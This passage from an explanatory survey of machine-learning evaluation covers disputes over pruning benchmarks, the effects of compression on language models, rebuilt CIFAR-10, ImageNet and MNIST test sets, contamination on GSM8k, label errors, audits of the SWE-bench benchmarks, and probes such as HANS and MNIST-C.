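Looking for a cause, Liu and colleagues found that magnitude pruning removed almost the same share of weights from each layer whether it ran before, during or after fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning barely changes the weights of a large pretrained network, a condition known as the lazy regime. A weight's size would then reflect what the network learned in pretraining and be a poor measure of its importance for the new task.

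Liu and colleagues therefore tried oBERT, a second-order pruning method, on CommonsenseQA. It did much better, but at 60% to 80% sparsity it was still about 10 points below the dense network and needed nine times as much fine-tuning. The improvement could have come from any of several changes made at once. Besides using a new pruning score, they left some layers unpruned, raised the learning rate again in each round of pruning, and used distillation, in which the sparse network learns to imitate the dense network's outputs.

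In *How to Prune Your Language Model*, Kurtic, Hoefler and Alistarh (2023) argue that the benchmark's set-up caused most of the failure. Kurtic and Alistarh had a stake in the outcome because they had helped develop oBERT, but the paper's main result concerns plain gradual magnitude pruning, one of the methods that had collapsed.

They first object to pruning the embeddings, the table that turns each word fragment and its position into a list of numbers. A network learns this table in pretraining and has little chance to rebuild it during a short fine-tuning run. In RoBERTa-large, the embeddings hold 14.5% of the weights but account for almost none of the computation, so pruning them saves storage but not time. Even at 98% sparsity, Kurtic and colleagues measured no extra speed from pruning the embeddings and the final classifier. Pruning the embeddings can also do a lot of damage, as with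 SNIP, which had removed 99.7% of the embedding weights at an overall sparsity of 36%.

Pruning embeddings does not always ruin a network's performance, however. Gale and colleagues also pruned the embeddings of their translation network, and even random pruning gave reasonable results. They trained the network for 500,000 steps while pruning it, which left it plenty of time to adjust.

The second objection is that the benchmark gave sparse networks the same short training schedule that suits a dense one, whatever the target sparsity. To show that this mattered, Kurtic and colleagues used oBERT to prune RoBERTa-large in one step, without retraining. Like the benchmark, they pruned the embeddings and classifier too. The network did not collapse until about 80% sparsity, and up to that point it beat all the benchmark's methods, which had been retrained. This test used a better pruning score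 than the other methods, but it shows that the network can lose most of its weights and still answer CommonsenseQA questions.

Their own recipe trains for longer and repeatedly raises the learning rate. It removes 70% of the weights in the first step, which gives the network more time to adapt to the last and most damaging cuts. It also uses distillation, with settings that make the dense network's outputs less one-sided and so more informative. On BERT, each of these choices improved results at 97% sparsity by about two to four points.

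With this recipe, gradual magnitude pruning recovered much of the dense model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA at 80 to 90% sparsity, and oBERT recovered more. On WinoGrande, Kurtic and colleagues tested only oBERT, which also retained far more accuracy than the benchmark's methods.

The sparsity figures in the two papers are not quite comparable. Kurtic and colleagues count only the encoder, the main body of the network, which has 302 million of RoBERTa-large's roughly 354 million weights. Removing 90% of the encoder removes

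$$\frac{0.9 \times 302}{354} \approx 77\%$$

of the whole network. This is still well past the 59% at which every method in the original experiment had fallen to chance.

Their reply covers two of the benchmark's datasets and one of its networks. The protein experiments are harder to explain away, because Liu and colleagues left ESM-1B's embeddings and classifier intact. The training schedule might still explain why ESM-1B, the larger network, tolerated less pruning than TAPE, though nobody in this exchange tested that. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the body of ESM-1B with a learning rate of one millionth, a hundred times lower than for TAPE, so its remaining weights could hardly change to make up for the lost ones.

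### Separating the task from the set-up

The CIFAR-10 and CommonsenseQA experiments differ in training as well as in task. Vision researchers usually train their networks from scratch for many passes through the data and prune along the way. RoBERTa was already pretrained and had 3,000 steps of fine-tuning to recover from pruning. Within the benchmark, CommonsenseQA was both the hardest commonsense task and the one with the least training. At 16 questions per step, its 3,000 steps covered 48,000 questions, counting repeats, compared with 760,000 for WinoGrande. Some of the apparent effect of difficulty could therefore be due to training time.

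Training time matters on ImageNet too. In *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization*, Kuznedelev, Kurtic and colleagues (2023) found that sparse networks trained on standard dense schedules look undertrained, because their training loss is still falling at the end and they still make predictions with low confidence. An earlier method, AC/DC, had produced a ResNet-50 with 95% sparsity and 73.1% accuracy after 100 passes through the data. Kuznedelev and colleagues raised the accuracy to 77.7% by extending the training and making other changes. At 98% sparsity, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 75.2%. Dense networks began to overfit when trained for longer, so the schedule that works best for them is a poor guide to training sparse networks.

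BERT on ordinary language tasks is a fairer comparison for RoBERTa on CommonsenseQA than any vision network, because both are pretrained language models that researchers fine-tune. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020), Tianlong Chen and colleagues found matching subnetworks at 40% to 90% sparsity, depending on the task. So even on ordinary tasks, the tolerance for pruning was lower and more variable than on CIFAR-10. They also left the embeddings unpruned, as did all seven language-model pruning papers that Kurtic and colleagues compared with the Sparsity May Cry benchmark.

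Kurtic and colleagues pruned the same network on three of these ordinary tasks. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, while MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and QQP (the Quora questions) come from GLUE. The 2020 figures are the best that Chen's team had obtained with gradual pruning or lottery tickets:

| BERT-base | SQuAD (F1) | MNLI (accuracy) | QQP (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 88.5 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
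| 90% sparse, 2020 results | 68.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| 90% sparse, new recipe | 87.9 | 82.7 | 90.8 |

Both sparse versions had 30 passes through the training data. With the 2020 methods, pruning lowered the score by 20.5 points on SQuAD, 9.5 on MNLI and 1.1 on QQP. Researchers would have concluded that 90% of the weights were nearly superfluous if they had tested only on QQP, and that removing them ruined the network if they had tested only on SQuAD. These results show the danger of narrow testing more clearly than the collapse on CommonsenseQA does, because the network and the sparsity are the same in each column.

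The last row supports Kurtic and colleagues. With the new recipe, the losses shrink to 0.6, 1.8 and 0.3 points, and MNLI replaces SQuAD as the most affected task. The large differences between tasks came mostly from a weakness in the earlier recipes that only some tasks exposed.

Sparsity May Cry found a failure that the familiar image tests had missed, but the failure came from default settings. That is useful to know because many people use them. The result does not show that pruned networks are incapable of the harder tasks, and on the two tasks where someone tried a better recipe, most of the collapse went away. But if a method needs far more training to work on a new task, a paper that reports only the final accuracy leaves out something users need to know.

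### When accuracy stays the same

A better recipe can restore a network's average accuracy without restoring all of its behaviour. Kuznedelev and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pruned vision networks were more prone to bias, less accurate under distribution shift, or more reliant on misleading patterns in the data. The evidence is mixed, because some of the same research found that sparse networks' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, and Liu and colleagues cite work in which pruning improved robustness to unfamiliar data.

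The same question applies to large language models, on a bigger scale. Retraining them is expensive, so developers often compress them with little or no retraining, either by pruning or by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight, for example, can take only 16 values. Researchers commonly checked the compressed model by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next word in a text.

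*Compressing LLMs* (2023), by Jaiswal of the Sparsity May Cry team and colleagues, introduced a harder set of tests called LLM-KICK. Pruning methods that could remove half of a model's weights with little change in perplexity noticeably hurt its performance on questions that required factual knowledge, even when they removed only 25 to 30% of the weights. Yet models with half their weights removed were still good at summarising a text or finding an answer in one. Pruning thus seems to damage the knowledge stored in a model more than its ability to use text it is given, a difference that perplexity had not shown. Quantisation did less harm than pruning.

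Even a direct measure of accuracy can miss changes in a model's behavior. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after compression. If 50 answers go from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the score stays the same, although the compressed model behaves differently on a tenth of the questions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) calls these changes flips and reports many of them in compressed models whose accuracy had barely moved. These models were also worse at open-ended conversation. A flip is not necessarily a loss of ability, because a model that was almost undecided between two answers can switch after a tiny change in its weights. But someone who replaces a model with its compressed version usually expects the same answers, which an unchanged score does not guarantee.

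More recent tests suggest that mild quantisation is fairly safe, while the harm from stronger quantisation varies by model and task. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found almost no loss on reasoning problems when models used 8 bits throughout, or 4 bits for the weights alone. Using fewer bits risked larger losses, depending on the model and the difficulty of the problem. *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?* (2025) found that 8-bit models performed nearly as well as the originals, while 4-bit models sometimes did much worse on very long inputs, especially in languages other than English.

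The two kinds of compression differ in a similar way on safety tests. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) tested models for problems such as bias, privacy leaks and harmful output. Quantising a model to 4 bits largely preserved its results, but pruning half its weights made them clearly worse.

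## New test sets and corrected labels for old benchmarks

The pruning experiments tested old methods on new tasks. Researchers can also check an old score by testing models on new items for the same task, or by checking the recorded answers to the existing items. New items show whether models can do more than pass one familiar test, and corrected answers show how many of a model's recorded errors were actual mistakes.

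### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. CIFAR-10's pictures come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails filed under about 75,000 keywords. Every CIFAR-10 picture has an exact copy there, so the team could look up the keywords behind each class. The most common keyword for airplanes was "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of ordinary airliners would have differed from the original.

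The researchers kept the 25 most common keywords for each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. One researcher took the role of the original student labellers and picked about 9,000 pictures from the rest of the collection that were similar to the existing ones for each keyword. A second researcher removed the unclear ones. They then sampled about 2,000 pictures in the original keyword proportions and removed near-copies of anything already in CIFAR-10. They ran no models until the set was finished, so that the models could not influence the choice of pictures.

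All 30 models did worse on the new pictures, by 4 to 15 percentage points. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with newer models and also rebuilt the ImageNet test. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to select those that showed the right object. The new ImageNet test has 10,000 photographs, ten per class, and accuracy on it was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original.

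| Test and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
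| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On ImageNet's five-guess measure, the best model fell from 96% to 90%. Recht and colleagues put that at about five years of progress.

The new scores follow the old ones almost along a straight line. Converted to error rates in percent, the lines are

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } e_{\text{new}} \approx 3.7 + 1.69\, e_{\text{old}}, \qquad \text{ImageNet: } e_{\text{new}} \approx 9.2 + 1.11\, e_{\text{old}}.$$

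Better models lost fewer points, but when accuracy is close to 100%, a small drop can be a large relative increase in errors. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, yet its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% on the old test set to 4.5% on the new one. Anyone who had used the old score to predict the model's error rate on new pictures of the same kind would have greatly underestimated it.

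### Why the order barely changed

In the first CIFAR-10 experiment no model moved by more than four places, and most of the moves were between models that were nearly tied to begin with. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose each picture has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill $s_j$, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a classifier's accuracy is

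$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Harder pictures mean a larger $\mu$, which lowers every accuracy but cannot change the order, because the formula always rises with skill. It can also stretch the gaps. With a suitable shift in difficulty, a classifier at 95% falls to about 85% and one at 90% falls to about 75%, so a 5-point lead becomes a 10-point lead.

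Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation, but it fits a pattern in their results. Cutout is a training trick that blanks out part of each picture. Adding it to one strong network raised the score by only 0.12 points on the old test, or 12 pictures in 10,000, but by about 1.5 points on the new one. The gain on the new test is only 1.8 standard errors if the scores with and without Cutout are treated as separate samples, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Cutout also helped a second network more on the new test, by 2.2 points compared with about 1 on the old one. A slightly harder test of the same kind may therefore reveal differences that a nearly saturated one hides.

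### What caused the drop

Most of the score drops on the new tests are too large to be due to chance, since each test's margin of error is only about one point. The newest models lost the least, which is evidence against adaptive overfitting as the main cause. Their designers had the most earlier results to learn from, so overfitting of this kind should have produced the largest drops in those models.

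Recht and colleagues tried several other explanations on CIFAR-10, one at a time:

- About 800 of the original test pictures are near-copies of training pictures, and most models get almost all of them right. This accounts for at most one point of the drop.
- Retuning a standard network's training settings for the new test raised its accuracy from 85.25% to only 85.84%.
- Adding half of the new pictures to the training data hardly helped on the other half. Accuracy went from 84.9% to about 85.2%, so the new pictures are probably not of a very different kind.
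- In a fourth check they shuffled the original data, so that pictures from the old training set became the test, and trained three networks again. Scores stayed close to the published ones.

The last result is strong evidence against overfitting to the official test pictures. Researchers had chosen these designs for their scores on those pictures, and the designs did just as well on other pictures from the original collection.

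The remaining possibility is that the new items are harder, which the team could measure on ImageNet. They defined a photograph's selection frequency as the share of workers who ticked it. They then built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs and checked all three for wrong labels. The first used the ten most-ticked photographs in each class, and models scored an average of 2.1 points higher on it than on the original test. The second used photographs that at least 70% of workers had ticked, and scores were 3.2 points lower than on the original. The third, the main remake, matched the selection frequencies of the original ImageNet photographs, and scores were 11.8 points lower. The choice among correctly labelled photographs could therefore change accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the worst and best networks since AlexNet.

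The matched set should have been as easy as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the measured selection frequency depended partly on luck. Flickr search results contain many poor matches, so a Flickr photograph that eight of ten workers selected had a fair chance of being a mediocre one with lenient judges. An ImageNet photograph with the same count had already passed an earlier round of selection, so it was more likely to be a clear picture that had been unlucky this time. Matching by these counts therefore paired ImageNet photographs with slightly worse ones from Flickr.

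For one illustrative choice of distributions, their model gives the mixture that results when $n$ workers judge each photograph:

$$p_{\text{remake}} = \frac{n}{n+4}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{4}{n+4}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}.$$

With ten workers, the remake would be 71% like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. Adding workers shrinks the Flickr share, but no finite number removes it. The team's check could not detect the problem because it reused the same counts, which were too high by chance. By those counts, the remake looked slightly easier than ImageNet, with an average selection frequency of 73% compared with 71%. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each photograph, the average was 80.7% for the remake and 85.2% for ImageNet.

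They then estimated how models would have scored if the two sets had matched. Using the new counts alone cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Counts from forty workers still contain some random error, and correcting for it statistically reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The remaining drop could come from adaptive overfitting or from some other difference between the photographs.

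Most of the ImageNet drop therefore comes from a flaw in the remade test set, and the "five years of progress" should shrink accordingly. The CIFAR-10 drop has not been corrected in this way. Two researchers chose those pictures by eye, so there are no worker counts to redo, and they may have unintentionally picked slightly harder ones. Still, people could recognise the pictures that most models got wrong. In a small human test in the 2019 study, people did about equally well on the old and new pictures that were hardest for the models.

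### The lost MNIST digits

A cleaner experiment would use items that the original makers had set aside and nobody had seen. MNIST offers almost exactly that. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest went missing. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the lost 50,000 from the government collection they came from. The published description of the image processing was incomplete, so they adjusted their own version until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel. Then they ran old and new methods on the official and the recovered digits:

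| Method | Error on the 10,000 official digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 (1990s network) | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Errors are consistently higher on the recovered digits, but only slightly. The gap is about 2.3 standard errors for VGG-11 and about 1.4 for ResNet-18. Because the recovered digits come from the same pool as the original test digits, flawed selection is a much less likely explanation here than on ImageNet.

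Some of the gap may come from adaptive overfitting over 25 years of use. Yadav and Bottou conclude that this "testing set rot" is real but much milder than people feared. The official 10,000 test digits may also have happened to be slightly easy, since nearly half were written by 48 Census employees with neat handwriting. The nearest-neighbour method, which labels a digit by finding the most similar training digits, has little to tune and so could hardly have overfitted, yet its error rate rose by about as many points as LeNet-5's.

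Models ranked in almost the same order on the recovered digits as on the official ones, except among those with near-perfect accuracy. VGG-11 classified four more of the 10,000 official test digits correctly than ResNet-18 but did worse on the recovered ones, and neither difference means much.

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable order to the paired comparison of models on the same items. In their example, two classifiers make 200 and 170 errors on 10,000 digits. The first alone misclassifies 40 digits, and the second alone misclassifies 10. The conclusion that the second is better would still hold after a correction for more than 4,500 such comparisons. But correcting for just 50 experiments gives the first classifier's 2% error rate a margin of error of half a percentage point, which is too wide to separate it from the second's 1.7%. Researchers can therefore keep using a test set to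 rank models long after reuse has made its absolute scores unreliable.

### New school mathematics problems

Contamination is a more serious rival explanation for language models than for these image classifiers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tests for contamination with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8k, a popular test of school mathematics. By June 2024 the top models were scoring over 95% on GSM8k.

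Human annotators wrote the problems without help from any language model. They saw three GSM8k problems as examples and wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem where the two answers differed. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, because large numbers are harder for models.

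Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways whether the new problems were harder than the old ones. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

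Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, and so did several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on the new set. At 75% accuracy, a score on 1,205 problems has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a gap of a point or two for one model could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the consistent gaps across whole families.

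To see if memorised problems were the cause, the team measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8k test. A model that has seen a text in training usually assigns it a higher probability. Models with higher probabilities did tend to have bigger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The paper also gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the link stronger.) There were telling exceptions:

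- Llemma, a mathematics model whose training data are public, had seen a few of the test problems and showed almost no drop.
- Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the biggest drops, assigned the test a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded the right chains of reasoning for GSM8k even if the problems themselves were absent.

Contamination therefore probably explains only part of the overfitting. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark by training on problems written to resemble it, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

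Even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The result is more worrying for rankings than the image experiments, where all the models' scores fell together. On the new math problems, some models lost 8 points and others lost none, so a GSM8k leaderboard could rank a model above a better one.

### Wrong answers in ten test sets

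New test items help little if their labels are unreliable. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used a method called confident learning to find suspect labels, because checking every label by hand would have been too expensive.

It starts with a model that predicts a probability for each possible label of an item, without having trained on that item. From these predictions the method estimates how often each true class has been mistaken for each other class, and hence how many errors to expect. It then ranks the items by the margin

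$$\hat p(\text{recorded label}) - \max_{\text{other labels}} \hat p(\text{label})$$

and flags those with the lowest values, where the model strongly prefers a different answer. Five online workers looked at each flagged item, or at a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. They saw the recorded label and the model's suggestion and said whether one, both or neither applied. If fewer than three of the five accepted the recorded label, it counted as an error.

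| Test set | Items | Errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 54 | 0.54% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 82 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 20,371 | 275 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 458 | 1.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 10.0 million | 390,000 (estimate) | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
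| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 585 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50.4 million | 5.1 million (estimate) | 10.12% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%. Workers rejected only about half of the flagged labels, so the human check was necessary. The count misses errors that the model did not flag. When experts examined a sample of ImageNet photographs, they found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones, which would bring ImageNet's total to about 20%. More than half of these unflagged problem cases were ambiguous, because both the recorded label and another one applied. Another label was clearly better than the recorded one in only 3.2% of all the unflagged photographs.

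The MNIST test set has only 15 label errors, but they would limit a model that read every digit correctly to a score of 99.85%, slightly below the best current methods.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the rankings of 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models. But when Northcutt and colleagues tested only on the mislabelled photographs that had a clear correct answer, the order nearly reversed. NASNet ranked first of 34 on the original labels of these photographs but 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large networks have learned the labellers' habits, including their recurring mistakes. They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of such photographs in the test set rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

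This reversal is less certain because of how the audit found the label errors. It used a ResNet-50 to flag suspicious ImageNet labels, so the photographs in question are ones where the network's prediction differed from the original label, and the corrected label is the one it predicted. This favors networks whose predictions tend to match ResNet-50's, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. Some of the effect may still be real, but a fair test would need errors that people found without a model's help.

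### Labels that hide a model's own mistakes

Beyer and colleagues (2020) had people label the ImageNet test photographs again, allowing several labels for each. Recent models had improved less on the new labels than on the old ones, which suggests that part of their apparent progress came from fitting the quirks of the original labels more closely.

Wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key can also make a model look better than it is, because researchers who know that a few percent of the answers are wrong tend to blame the model's last few percent of errors on the test and move on to a harder one. Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by removing or correcting the faulty and ambiguous questions in existing language-model benchmarks. They called the results platinum benchmarks, on which a reliable model should get everything right. Leading models still made mistakes, even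 on simple school mathematics. Label noise had been hiding real failures, and a harder benchmark would not have revealed them because it would have tested something else.

### Two audits of software tests

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, is a real problem that users reported in one of 12 Python projects. The model gets the report and the code and writes a fix. Hidden tests, which serve as the answer key, check whether the fix works. These tests came from the programmers who originally solved the problem, so passing them sometimes requires matching details of that solution.

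The best score had crept up from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when the company that had helped to create the benchmark asked what the remaining failures were. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

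- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution need not have. One test looked for a function with a specific name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% of audited tasks comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score so far. The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was bound to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient.

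Some models had passed the faulty tests, and OpenAI suspected contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for at least some tasks, and one needed only the task's identification number. This proves that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but not how much the exposure raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the *SWE-bench Verified* results page from the research group Epoch AI now carries the label "Flawed".

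OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, this harder benchmark from Scale AI has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents examined these further, a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

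The ceiling is above 70%, even though about 30% of the tasks are broken, because models can pass some of the broken ones. The best score, 80.3%, is about 587 tasks. If 249 are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56.

Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that they accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks. The model also passed at least 36 other tasks whose tests or instructions the engineers considered unfair. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the engineers may have been too severe. The score therefore has errors in both directions, and nobody can tell from it how much of the software work a model can do. Neither audit reports the models' scores on the sound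 tasks alone, which would show whether their ranking changes.

### Rankings without reliable scores

Moritz Hardt, who devised the Ladder with Blum, defends benchmarks because their rankings can stay valid when their absolute scores do not. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The image experiments support his defense well. The order of models held on new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, on 50,000 recovered digits, with corrected labels, and even on ImageNot, which resembles ImageNet only in size. A valid ranking may be enough for a researcher choosing which of two designs to build on.

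The defence of old benchmarks is weaker when some models were trained on more of the test than others, as may be true of language models on GSM8k and SWE-bench Verified. It is also weaker when scores are near the maximum, because the remaining differences between models are so small that a few wrong labels or a new sample of items can reverse them.

A ranking also can't reveal a failure that all the models share. Suppose every model on a leaderboard misreads crossed sevens, and a new test includes them as a share $w$ of its items. A model with accuracy $a_j$ on everything else then scores $(1-w)\,a_j$. Every score falls by the same proportion, so the order stays the same whether crossed sevens make up 1% of the test or half of it.

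The new CIFAR-10 test set contains pictures that people can recognise but all 30 models got wrong. Recht and colleagues note that the convolutional networks, the dominant kind at the time, made many of the same errors. Even the highest-ranked model may therefore be unfit for a particular job. A post office that wants to sort mail by machine, for example, needs the model's absolute score on each kind of handwriting it receives to estimate how many letters the machine will missort.

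## Probing models that already score near the top

To find failures that rankings and average scores hide, researchers can guess what a model might be doing wrong and write items that would expose it. They can also alter items the model already gets right, or ask the same question again.

### Shortcuts in sentence pairs

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from a guess about MNLI, the GLUE task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were comparing the words of the two sentences instead of working out what they meant. They described three shortcuts that a model could be using:

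| Shortcut | The model assumes that a sentence implies | A pair where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

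In the top pair, every word of "The doctor paid the actor" also appears in the first sentence, "The doctor was paid by the actor", so a model that relies on lexical overlap answers that the second sentence follows from the first. It doesn't follow, because the actor paid the doctor. To answer correctly, the model has to account for "was" and "by", which swap the roles of the two people.

The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs for which the shortcuts predict that the second sentence follows from the first. That prediction is right for half of the pairs and wrong for the other half. BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, performed much like a model that used only the shortcuts. It was nearly always right on the pairs where they work. On the pairs where they fail, it was right less than a fifth of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

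MNLI had not exposed this because the shortcuts rarely fail on its data. Among its 393,000 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 where lexical overlap gives the right answer and only 261 where it gives the wrong one. If the MNLI test has a similar mix, a model that got every pair of the latter kind wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point. BERT could learn to avoid the shortcuts, since adding HANS-like pairs to the training data largely fixed the problem. MNLI was not saturated at 84%, so the failure went unnoticed mainly because of the test's make-up rather than the high score.

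### Corrupted digits

MNIST was already saturated when Mu and Gilmer (2019) created *MNIST-C* by applying 15 kinds of corruption to its test images. Some, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, imitate a bad camera or bad light. Others shift or rotate the digit, or draw a dotted line across it. Mu and Gilmer checked by eye that people could still read the digits.

They tested a plain convolutional network alongside several models with some claim to being sturdier, including networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images with small changes designed to mislead them. The table gives the accuracy of four of the six models in percent:

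| Model | Clean digits | MNIST-C average | Brightness | Fog | Shifted digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.22 | 91.21 | 97.32 | 91.68 | 56.33 |
| Capsule network | 99.39 | 77.60 | 19.67 | 16.31 | 63.73 |
| ABS (a generative model) | 98.99 | 82.46 | 98.08 | 52.14 | 50.24 |
| One adversarially trained network | 98.45 | 78.86 | 10.36 | 50.08 | 60.36 |

The capsule network had the best score of the six models on clean digits, with a lead of 17 digits in 10,000, but it had the worst average on MNIST-C and the worst score on fog. The adversarially trained network did no better than guessing on brightened digits. Rankings mostly held in the previous experiments with new test sets, where the new items were of the same kind as the old ones, but they changed here, where the images were of a different kind.

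The averages include the clean digits as a sixteenth condition. Without them, the plain network averages 90.7%. More than half of its errors on the corrupted images come from two corruptions, shifting the digit and reducing it to its edges. MNIST digits are all centred, so the network had not been trained on digits near the border.

Mu and Gilmer also chose the corruptions, and set their strength, so that models would lose accuracy. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how a digit reader would do in a real sorting office, where the camera might be good and the digits roughly centred. The result does show that networks with 99% accuracy on the clean test have large weaknesses which that test cannot detect.

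Training on a given corruption removed nearly all the errors it caused, just as HANS-like pairs had helped BERT, but it helped little on average with corruptions not used in training. When Mu and Gilmer trained the plain network on 30 of their original pool of 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. For some corruptions accuracy fell, as with images that had an inverted stripe down the middle, where it dropped from 91% to 75%.

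### Equal scores, different networks

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

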